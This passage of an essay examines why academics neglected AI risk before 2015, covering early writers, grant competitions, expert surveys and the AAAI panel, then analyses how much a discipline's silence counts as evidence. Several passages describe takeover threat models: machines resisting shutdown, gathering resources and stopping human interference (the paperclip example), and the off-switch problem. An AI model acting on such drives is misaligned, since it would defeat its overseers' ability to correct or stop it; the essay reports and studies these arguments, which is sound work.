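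They can reply that the early work depended on unusual arrangements. Crutzen was answering a journal's invitation, Schwarz had a powerful patron, and Shor could spend months on a long shot at a company laboratory without telling anyone. As far as these accounts show, no grant panel funded any of these first steps. On this version of the view, institutions do the most harm between a question's first appearance and its first striking result, when researchers are most needed but have the least reason to work on it. SETI may never have left that stage. But Yoneya's independent discovery suggests that a good idea doesn't always depend on one lucky person.

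String theory is harder for the judgement view to explain. If physicists avoid questions they can't test, they should have avoided this one. Presumably they took it up because they could still check one another's calculations. If the anomalies had not cancelled, the theory would have been in deep trouble, and the new versions gave theorists plenty of problems they could solve. This fits well with Peter Medawar's idea of science as the art of the soluble. But it also means that the number of people working on string theory is better evidence of how many soluble problems it offers than of whether strings exist.

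People sometimes neglected speculative questions without examining the case for them. Some of the physicists who ignored string theory between 1974 and 1984 may not have known what Scherk and Schwarz had proposed, and the senators who stopped NASA's SETI searches weren't astronomers. Expert judgement explains the lack of interest in SETI better than it explains the cancellation. Astronomers could reasonably prefer projects sure to find something. However, *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* (2018) argues that much of the most exciting work in physics and astronomy looks for things that may not exist, and that radio searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

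## Why few academics studied AI risk before 2015

Before 2015, AI risk research resembled SETI more than string theory. Few people worked on it, private donors funded most of it, and hardly any university department would have hired someone to do it. But unlike SETI, it had a large related discipline. Thousands of computer scientists were trying to make machines more intelligent, and any of them could have asked what would happen if they succeeded.

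### Who worked on it

The basic worry dates back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

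*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes most work on AI risk before 2000 as extremely speculative. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, warned in a 1993 essay that a "singularity" of runaway technological progress could end in human extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic and expected the singularity in 2045. In his book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe".

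In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. The institute set out to build a safe advanced AI and only later concentrated on the dangers. Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an influential paper on how goal-seeking machines would probably behave.

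These writers argued that a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Bostrom holds that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, however trivial. Whatever the goal, the machine would usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and gathering resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and Bostrom calls the pattern instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop people from interfering. People might be unable to prevent this if the machine were much more capable than they were.

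A few academics took up the subject before 2015. The philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the singularity in 2010, and Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of expert forecasts in 2011. In December 2012 Oxford hosted two conferences on general-purpose AI and its risks, with 111 attendees in total. Bostrom brought the arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014).

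### Whether grant panels refused the work

One institutional explanation is that grant panels rejected proposals to study AI risk. Nobody seems to have produced any rejected proposals, though funders seldom publish rejections. The main organisations didn't depend on grant panels. The Singularity Institute relied on donations, and Bostrom's institute belonged to an Oxford school that the technology writer James Martin had endowed.

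The better explanation is that people didn't write the proposals. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with dangerous technologies, held the first large grant competition for making AI safe, mostly with money from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 of them shared about $7 million. Good odds can't have drawn the applicants, because only about one in eight succeeded, a lower rate than the most interdisciplinary proposals could expect in Australia. The change was that a funder had said it wanted such work.

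Researchers had been holding back less work on AI risk than the number of applications to the 2015 grant competition suggests. The competition also covered law, economics and the reliability of ordinary software, and some applicants had probably adapted existing projects. The largest grant, of $1.5 million, went to Bostrom and colleagues at Oxford and Cambridge, who already worked in the field. Opinion among AI researchers had also shifted by 2015, so a similar competition in 2009 might have drawn far fewer proposals.

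### Whether the subject damaged careers

Alexander Kruel, who had no academic position, collected some of the best testimony from the time by emailing experts questions about AI risk for the discussion site LessWrong. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the published interviews to between 2011 and 2013. Kruel's first instalment contained three full interviews and short replies from 11 other people, who either didn't answer the questions or didn't want their answers published.

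Their reasons varied. Two said they lacked the expertise, and one of them added that they might say more in private in a bar. One didn't feel comfortable answering publicly, and another's employer forbade it. A roboticist habitually avoided speculation. Three explained why they thought the questions were confused or premature, and one of these called speculating about AI a waste of time best left to science fiction writers. So a few of the 11 may have been protecting their reputations, but at least as many were giving a professional opinion.

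Later testimony describes more ridicule. A student who joined the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013 has recalled expecting that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it, and finding that most hadn't really thought about it. When the student said over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", the others reacted as if this were crazy, and open mockery continued for some time. This is one person's memory of the arguments more than a decade later, and that person now feels vindicated.

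Ridicule doesn't necessarily end careers. The Montreal student went on to a doctorate and stayed in the field. Shane Legg, who told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century, had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. The people who wrote most about the subject had little to lose. Yudkowsky had no academic career to damage, and Bostrom ran his own institute. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, was a senior professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. This fits the prediction that people with secure positions speak first, but the same pattern would appear if junior researchers had less time for distant problems. These accounts are also unlikely to include anyone whom the subject drove out of academia.

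Interviews with scientists suggest that lack of interest was another reason. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half in AI and the rest in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields. The most prominent theme was an "engineering mindset", a preference for understanding and building things that leaves little curiosity about rules and consequences. One senior AI researcher found policy questions "boring and distressing" and would have preferred never to think about them.

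These interviewees rarely blamed academic incentives. When asked what might make AI development safer, a senior academic hesitated, then suggested regulating big technology companies. One AI researcher said that only a small minority took arguments about misaligned AI seriously, and that most people at Yudkowsky's institute weren't AI researchers.

Many interviewees said they cared more about these matters than their colleagues did. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, which would support the institutional view, or that people who care may be more willing to give interviews. The interviews also took place several years after 2015 and were about governing risky research, so they are only indirect evidence of why people had chosen other topics a decade earlier. Still, the engineering mindset is a plausible cause of neglect, even among researchers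 who had neither a fear of studying AI risk nor a considered opinion about it. People who enjoy building things get quick feedback from their experiments but none from speculating about superintelligence.

### Where the papers appeared

The main early publications appeared in a scattered collection of places.

| Year | Author | Subject | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener | Machines with the wrong purpose | *Science* |
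| 1965 | Good | Intelligence explosion | *Advances in Computers*, a book series |
| 1993 | Vinge | Singularity | Proceedings of a NASA symposium |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Designing a friendly AI | Singularity Institute |
| 2003 | Bostrom | Paperclip example | Conference volume |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Drives of goal-seeking machines | Proceedings of a conference on general AI |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Singularity | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
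| 2011 | Baum and the Goertzels | Expert forecasts | *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* |
| 2012 | Bostrom | Goals of intelligent machines | *Minds and Machines* |
| 2014 | Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Past AI predictions | *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2014 | Bostrom | *Superintelligence* | Oxford University Press |

Some journals published work on AI risk. *Science* printed Wiener's warning, and by 2010 philosophers could publish on the singularity in ordinary journals. But none of the later papers appeared in a leading technical AI journal or at a leading AI conference, where a young computer scientist would need to publish. Editors may have rejected them, or nobody may have submitted them. Most had no experiments or theorems, and many came from outside AI research, so a technical editor could have declined them as out of scope.

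One willing editor, the philosopher Vincent Müller, seems to have made a real difference. He edited the 2012 special issue of *Minds and Machines* that included Bostrom's paper and the 2014 special issue on the risks of general AI that included the one by Armstrong and colleagues, and he organised conferences on the subject. Authors evidently had papers to offer once someone considered the topic suitable, though few enough to fit into a couple of special issues.

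### Forecasts that failed

AI researchers also had a particular reason to avoid talking about machines as capable as people, since their predecessors had promised them too often. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the council cut its support. American military funding shrank too. Funding returned in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, but dried up again when these disappointed their buyers. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

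Concern about AI was respectable in the early 1970s. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial and a few chose "overwhelming", but no research programme followed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports this result from Michie's paper in *Nature*.

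The argument for AI risk assumes that someone will build human-level AI, and failed forecasts had made that assumption hard to discuss. After the AI winters, a researcher who talked about human-level AI sounded like the people whose predictions had lost the field its funding. Most researchers turned to narrower problems, such as scheduling and translation, on which they could show progress. A minority who still wanted to build broadly capable machines called their work "artificial general intelligence" and held separate conferences. Anyone who wanted to discuss the danger of human-level AI had to find an audience there or among philosophers.

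Much of this was sensible. After several decades of missed predictions, researchers had reason to expect the next one to fail too, and work on narrower problems produced useful technology. At a 2006 conference to mark 50 years of AI, 41 per cent of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, told Kruel that concern about the risks was low because the technology was well behind what people had predicted.

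Missed forecasts of advanced AI are evidence about how long it will take to build, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would be safe. A discipline could have expected to wait 50 years and still assigned a few people to the question, as in Philip Kitcher's model of how a scientific community should divide its labour. Researchers' caution about dates seems to have spread to the whole subject. This is more like a reputation trap, in which people avoid a subject for fear of losing standing, than a judgement about the risk.

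### Experts who examined the argument

The best evidence of considered judgement comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including some of the most prominent people in the field. They discussed the issues by email and phone for several months and met in California in February 2009.

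Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that one of the panel's three subgroups considered the pace of progress and the loss of control. Participants reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and were sceptical about both that prospect and large-scale loss of control. The group wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to explain "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

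This is an odd example of dissent because the interim report doesn't explain why they were comfortable. When someone later asked David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, whether there had been progress in sharing those reasons, he replied that many people had supported the wording. He thought that an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and said he was trying very hard to bring one about. Horvitz told a radio interviewer that he had mixed feelings. The range of opinion on the panel was therefore wider than its published scepticism suggested.

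The panel's members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of the intelligence explosion. If AI researchers had acted on this, there would have been a modest literature by 2012. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that long-running study to the panel, but five years had passed by then. Expert judgement can explain why nobody treated the problem as urgent, but not why so little of the research the experts recommended got done.

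Kruel's interviews record individual opinions and the reasons for them. *Interview series on risks from AI*, which lists the interviews, names 36 people, including famous AI researchers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Among the early respondents, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from badly designed AI was Brandon Rohrer's "less than 1 per cent". The lowest was zero, from Pat Hayes, a well-known AI researcher who called the whole idea "ludicrous".

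Hayes's reasons show how an expert can reject the argument without addressing it. He said that a machine would have no friendly or unfriendly feelings about people, and no lust for power, unless someone built them in. He imagined a machine like an unworldly scholar who wants to be left alone to think. But Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument doesn't involve feelings, and a machine whose only goal was to answer questions could still seek more computers to answer them with. Hayes knew the mathematical theory of ideal learning machines but considered it irrelevant to real AI, so his mistake didn't come from general ignorance of the subject. Peter Bentley of University College London, another dismissive respondent, argued that computers with any intelligence would be friendly because humans are so dangerous to oppose. This comes closer to answering the argument, but it wouldn't apply to a machine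 that expected to win.

Other researchers had better objections. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina expected people to be worried enough to take precautions, although he thought awareness of the risks was probably too low. Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. He also gave an even chance that by 2050 machines would do 80 per cent of jobs as well as people do. Despite his low estimate of the risk, he wanted research on making AI friendly to start at once with a little more money and to grow as the technology advanced.

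### What a survey found

Müller and Bostrom began the largest survey of the period in late 2012. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. They asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table shows each group's average probabilities.

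| Group | Replies | Response rate | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

The overall figure of 31 per cent for a bad or catastrophic outcome comes mainly from two groups who attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. These groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies. The most-cited authors, who are the best guide to opinion in the discipline, gave a combined 21 per cent.

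Only 29 of the 100 authors replied, so the average could be misleading. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who belonged to the first group, refused to answer a questionnaire he thought biased, and called discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom urged 28 people who hadn't responded to do so, but only three did. If all 71 authors who didn't reply would have put the chance of any bad outcome at zero, the average for the full 100 would be about 6 per cent, including about 2 per cent for an existential catastrophe. Even that is much higher than the panel's language suggests, and far too high to justify having almost nobody study the question.

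However, these were quick answers to a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom had tried to keep short, and it didn't ask whether respondents had read the arguments. Someone who has never considered a question may well spread their probability over all the options. Respondents could also think the machines were fairly likely to cause a catastrophe but wouldn't arrive for centuries. The survey is good evidence that leading AI researchers hadn't collectively rejected the possibility of a catastrophe, but weak evidence that many of them were worried.

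### Dissent and unfamiliarity

No evidence from before 2015 directly shows how many AI researchers had encountered the argument for AI risk, but a later survey measured this when the argument was much better known. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those approached. About 63 per cent of them, and 70 per cent of the academics, had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Only 2 per cent knew as little about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The respondents least concerned about AI risk tended to be the least familiar with the ideas behind it.

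Worried people are more likely to read about AI safety, so this doesn't show that reading about it causes worry. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a fellowship on AI safety, and their presence alone would strengthen the pattern. But if most academic researchers couldn't explain a central part of the argument more than a decade after Omohundro published it, it is very unlikely that many could have in 2010.

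Before 2015, a few AI researchers had examined the argument and rejected it or thought it premature, notably members of the AAAI panel. Others, such as Hayes, had rejected a version that its proponents didn't hold. Russell, Legg and a few more had accepted the argument. The rest had probably never considered it in any detail, so their lack of publications on the subject doesn't show that they rejected it.

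Peter Medawar's explanation of neglect could still apply to people who had heard the argument, because for a long time it offered them little to work on. One of the first technical problems to emerge was how to give a machine an off switch that it won't try to stop people from using. If the machine values being switched off less than carrying on, it has a reason to resist, and if it values being switched off more, it has a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. Burden and colleagues describe work by Nate Soares and others showing that even exact indifference causes trouble, because the machine then loses nothing by taking large risks. A student could work on this with pencil and paper, using probabilities and numerical measures of preference, which had been standard tools since the middle of the twentieth century. The lack of soluble problems before 2014 was therefore partly a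 result of how few people had looked for them.

### The 2016 argument over surveys

Two years after Bostrom's book, Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, asked fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers honoured by the association, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. In *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that most experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

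Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni's poll hadn't asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that as evidence that experts weren't worried, even though Russell was one of the best-known people warning about AI. Dafoe and Russell added that nobody would dismiss climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. For evidence about threats, they cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited authors put the chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome at 15 per cent or more.

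Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. But their own figure is less impressive than it sounds, because more than half of 29 replies could be as few as 15 people, and a 15 per cent chance of an outcome that is "on balance bad" needn't involve extinction. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that claims about the risk should rest on data.

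Etzioni had been on the AAAI panel in 2009, as had Andrew Ng, who became known for comparing worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Two of the best-known sceptics had taken part in the discipline's one formal discussion of the subject. Their opposition was informed, so it deserves more weight than the indifference of someone who had never heard the argument. But both emphasised that the danger was far away. That is a reason to work on the problem later, and it depends on a forecast that new results could overturn.

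### From 2012 to 2015

New results began to arrive in 2012, when a team led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition competition with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides from about five years after the AAAI panel, the panel's other chair, Bart Selman, says that members had considered the warnings too alarmist, partly because they came from outside AI. He says a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear after more than 50 years of attempts.

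This supports the judgement view, since experts revised an opinion when the evidence changed, but it also shows how their judgement could go wrong. Selman notes that nobody in the field had predicted the breakthrough, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. As the Montreal student remembers it, the people closest to the breakthrough, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played down the risk at first, and Bengio blamed the alarm on people reading too much science fiction.

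Deep learning also doesn't explain all of the interest, because some of it began earlier. Chalmers's article, the conferences in Oxford and Müller's first special issue were all finished or in preparation before most people knew about the Toronto result.

*Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, soon after Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published a warning about AI in *The Independent*. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and journalists covered it widely. Many AI researchers were annoyed, but they now had to respond in public to an argument they had been able to ignore. The book contained few new technical results, so its effect suggests that academics had neglected the subject in large part because it was unfamiliar. Bostrom's Oxford post and publisher probably helped too, just as Price had hoped Cambridge's reputation would help other such subjects.

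In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. An accompanying list of research priorities included the problem of machines that resist being switched off alongside uncontroversial work on law, economics and software testing. If a reputation trap had been keeping people away, the letter was a good way to weaken it, because signing didn't commit anyone to a belief in superintelligence. For the same reason, the signatures don't show how many signatories had come to believe in the danger. The grants followed in July, which supports the view that researchers had lacked money and a sympathetic funder.

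Each of these events supports a different explanation, but they happened within three years and helped to cause one another. Progress in deep learning made readers take Bostrom's book more seriously. Musk recommended the book, then funded most of the grants offered by the charity that had organised the letter. By the time researchers applied for those grants, they had new evidence about AI, a better-known argument, money and the backing of respected people, so nobody can tell which of these persuaded them.

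A clean test would need a large grant competition in 2009, or a breakthrough in AI without an accompanying book or letter. The nearest substitute is the growth of research on other catastrophes. Most of the publications that Jehn and colleagues counted aren't about AI, and deep learning can't explain why those have multiplied since 2010. Their growth suggests that donors, dedicated institutes and greater respectability had some effect of their own. These factors could have had a similar effect on research on AI risk, but the comparison doesn't show how large it was.

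AI risk is much better established as a subject now, though Burden and colleagues are premature in calling it an academic discipline, since few universities have a department for it. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and many other prominent scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About three-quarters of the experts in Field's survey agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 42 per cent thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. In 2026 the former Montreal student wrote that concern about extinction finally seemed to be going mainstream, but that it had seemed to be before.

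## How much a discipline's silence counts as evidence

Someone who came across the case for AI risk in 2010 might have dismissed it without reading much of it, thinking that computer scientists would be discussing the danger if it were real. People often reason like this, and they are often right. A column in the Illinois Times gives the example of a sports fan who hears nothing about a trade and can assume that the team still has its star player. The columnist also describes telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard about it, but journalists had given the fall little coverage.

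### When silence justifies disbelief

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in work that includes *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit him with the first systematic account and list his five conditions. A source must investigate claims of this kind, cover them reliably, and have had enough time to do so. The person must have heard nothing, and must be in a position to hear any report.

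For a discipline, this means asking whether experts would have looked into the claim, whether they would have reported what they found, and whether the report would have reached us. The last question is easy to forget. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with another philosopher, Axel Gelfert, that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first finds it. The columnist's friend overlooked this, since economists had studied poverty and reported on it.

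Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends Goldberg's idea from news to expert opinion. Suppose a video attacks some part of climate science and the viewer can't find a reply to it. Levy thinks the viewer may still reason that "if that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by now". This is safe if experts deal with objections worth answering and change their minds when they should, and if the public would hear about the change. Hrishikesh Joshi holds that experts must publicly answer even bad objections if anyone is to trust them. Levy replies that people who can't judge the objections can't judge the answers either, so watching the exchange wouldn't help them.

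Levy limits the argument to the broad outlines of subjects that matter to public policy. If volcanologists changed their minds about when Santorini erupted in the Bronze Age, most of us would never find out. AI risk in 2010 was closer to that case than to climate change, because journalists wrote little about it. Even a large shift of opinion among specialists could have happened without the public hearing about it.

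The argument also works best where experts have already reached a conclusion and somebody objects to it. Levy infers that because experts are reliable about their subject, they would notice a good objection. But a chemist can be reliable about chemical reactions and still miss an important question that is half economics. For questions like that, there may be no group whose reliability we can appeal to.

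Experts can make the same inference about one another. Hundleby (2021) observes in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* that relying on coverage is convenient because it keeps the exchange of arguments to a minimum. If everyone in a field relies on it, nobody looks into the question. The Montreal student found that few deep learning researchers had done so. Levy accepts that a person who wrongly dismisses a good objection may feel just as justified as one who rightly dismisses a bad one.

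### Arguments from silence

Historians face a similar problem when an ancient writer doesn't mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* explains a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. The historian assumes that the event happened, then estimates the chance that the writer would have noticed it, the chance that a writer who noticed it would have recorded it, and the chance that the record would have survived. Multiplying the three gives roughly the probability that we would have a record today.

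A record of an event reaches us only if a writer noticed the event and wrote it down, and the text survived. If each step had a 90 per cent chance, an event that happened would leave us a record 73 per cent of the time, and finding none would raise the probability that it never happened from 50 to 79 per cent. If each step had a 67 per cent chance, we would have a record only 30 per cent of the time, and finding none would raise the probability from 50 to only 59 per cent. An argument from silence can therefore be weak even when each step is likely.

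Silence is weaker evidence when information has to pass through more steps to reach us. In the nineteenth century Walter Cassels argued that Papias, an early bishop, hadn't known the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. Milstead points out that, for us to have such a report, both men would have had to notice the relevant text, write about it, and have their writing survive. If each of these six steps had a probability of 0.6, Eusebius's silence would raise the probability that Papias didn't know the Gospels only from 50 to about 51 per cent. An outsider who judges a discipline by what newspapers report about it has much the same problem.

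Arguing from a discipline's silence is not necessarily a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples of reasoning from a lack of evidence are legitimate but weak.

### Which conditions institutions weaken

Most of the institutional mechanisms affect whether experts would have looked into a question. Credit and tenure deadlines steer researchers towards other questions, and people who expect ridicule don't apply for grants. A reputation trap also discourages those who have looked from saying what they found.

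Journals mainly affect reporting. If a paper without a natural journal ends up in a conference volume or on a website, specialists who rely on their usual journals may never see it. A literature search may also miss a paper that uses a special vocabulary. Both problems make a discipline's silence weaker evidence, because they make it less likely that a report would have reached us.

Whether a question gets studied depends less on the measured penalties for interdisciplinary work than on how many people try to study it. Suppose that 20 people apply for grants to study a question. The chance that at least one of them wins is 99 per cent at the success rate of the narrowest Australian proposals, and 96 per cent at the rate of the most interdisciplinary ones. With two applicants, the chances fall to 37 and 27 per cent, and with none they are zero, however fair the reviewers are.

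A barrier to research weakens the evidence from a discipline's silence only if it holds back good questions. Peer review that stops hopeless projects and lets promising ones through makes silence slightly more informative, because a good question would have got past it. So showing that a discipline discourages strange ideas isn't enough to discount its silence.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a question deserves serious study, and the observation is that the discipline is silent about it. The rule for changing one's mind is

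odds after hearing the silence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that, before considering what the experts have done, we give a question a 0.2 chance of deserving serious study. In a discipline without barriers, the chance of silence might be 0.3 if the question deserves study and 0.95 if it doesn't, since researchers occasionally pursue hopeless questions. The ratio of these chances is about 0.32, so silence lowers the odds that the question deserves study from 0.25 to 0.079, which is a probability of about 0.07.

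With strong barriers, the probability of silence is high whether the question deserves study (0.85) or not (0.98). The ratio rises to 0.87, and silence lowers the probability that the question deserves study only from 20 to about 18 per cent. If strong barriers and no barriers are equally likely, the average probabilities of silence are 0.575 and 0.965, and the probability that the question deserves study falls to about 13 per cent. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 questions, of which 200 deserve study.

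| | Deserve study, meet silence | Don't deserve study, meet silence | Share of silent questions that deserve study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barriers | 60 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 7% |
| Strong barriers | 170 of 200 | 784 of 800 | 18% |
| Even odds on barriers | 115 of 200 | 772 of 800 | 13% |

All these numbers are invented, but they give a rough idea of how much an institutional explanation matters. The logarithm of the ratio is a convenient measure of the strength of evidence, because the logarithms of independent pieces of evidence add up. By that measure, strong barriers remove about seven-eighths of the evidence that silence would otherwise provide, and an even chance of such barriers removes a little over half. An outsider who can't tell whether the barriers exist should therefore still discount silence heavily.

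A discipline's silence about a question is uninformative only if the discipline is equally likely to ignore questions that deserve study and questions that don't. If it would ignore 98 per cent of both, our starting probability of 0.2 stays at 0.2. Advocates of neglected causes sometimes dismiss silence because experts would have kept quiet anyway, but this assumes that experts would be just as quiet about a good question as about a bad one. That is a strong claim about any discipline, because good questions usually have at least some advantage in attracting people.

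A discipline's silence counts in a question's favour only if silence is more likely when the question deserves study than when it doesn't. This was the case in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that their governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. But Flerov had seen an active field go quiet, and wartime secrecy gave him a reason to connect the quiet with the importance of the work. There is no such clue when almost nobody has ever worked on a topic.

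In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the purely probabilistic view that absence of evidence counts only when we would strongly expect to find some. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect that, yet they still use missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are right to, because it helps them investigate the assumptions surrounding a hypothesis. Using likelihood ratios answers part of the objection, since absence can then be weak evidence even when a find was improbable. But Brewer's advice suits neglected questions well, because the useful response to a discipline's silence is often to find out whether anyone there has looked.

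### Dissent

When experts have examined a claim and rejected it, we know they looked, and if we have read their reasons, we know they reported what they found. We can still doubt their judgement. Suppose an expert who examines the case for a question would reject it with probability 0.3 if it deserves study and 0.8 if it doesn't. One such rejection lowers our starting probability that the question deserves study from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. In this example, rejection by a single expert who has read the arguments is much stronger evidence than the silence of an entire discipline when barriers are strong.

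An expert's rejection of a claim is strong evidence against it only if the expert rejected the actual argument. Pat Hayes did not do so when he dismissed AI risk, so his dismissal should have a likelihood ratio closer to 1, which makes it weaker evidence. An expert who rejects a claim as premature may also agree that it should be studied later.

Several dissenting experts are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on how they reached their opinions. Alexandra (2014) describes an argument by the philosopher Alvin Goldman about "non-discriminating reflectors", people who accept whatever an expert tells them, regardless of its merits. If Bob is one and believes a claim only because Andrew told him, then hearing it from Bob gives Charles no further reason to believe it once he has heard it from Andrew.

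Members of a discipline seldom copy one another so completely, but they read the same textbooks and learn the same sense of what is plausible. If five experts independently reject a question, with the probabilities above, our 20 per cent should fall to about 0.2 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that their shared training would have made all five reject it regardless, the figure falls only to about 6 per cent. A small chance of a common blind spot therefore removes most of the evidence that the extra experts would add.

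Adding more experts can make matters worse. If ten reject the question unanimously, the same calculation gives about 11 per cent, because ten people judging independently would seldom all agree, even about a bad question. Complete agreement begins to suggest a shared assumption. Rejections from people with different training are stronger evidence. Most AI researchers had learned from the AI winters to distrust talk of human-level machines, so on AI risk a sceptical economist or psychologist who had read the arguments would have added more evidence than another sceptical computer scientist.

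Advocates can misuse silence too. In GiveWell (2011), a conversation between that charity evaluator and the Singularity Institute, the institute mentioned the support of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and he became a donor after finding none. His search was sensible. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that the absence of a good argument for a claim can, under certain conditions, count against it, and the same reasoning should apply to the absence of a good rebuttal. But few people had studied the subject closely by then. The experts Tallinn met might well have had no rebuttal ready even if a good one was possible, just as they would have had no research to show him even if the danger was real.

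### Objections

A sceptic can say that advocates are no more reliable than the silent majority, because they are selected too. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length the economist Philip Trammell's description of how this happens. People who find the first argument for an unusual claim unconvincing lose interest, and only those who like it go on to hear the second. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

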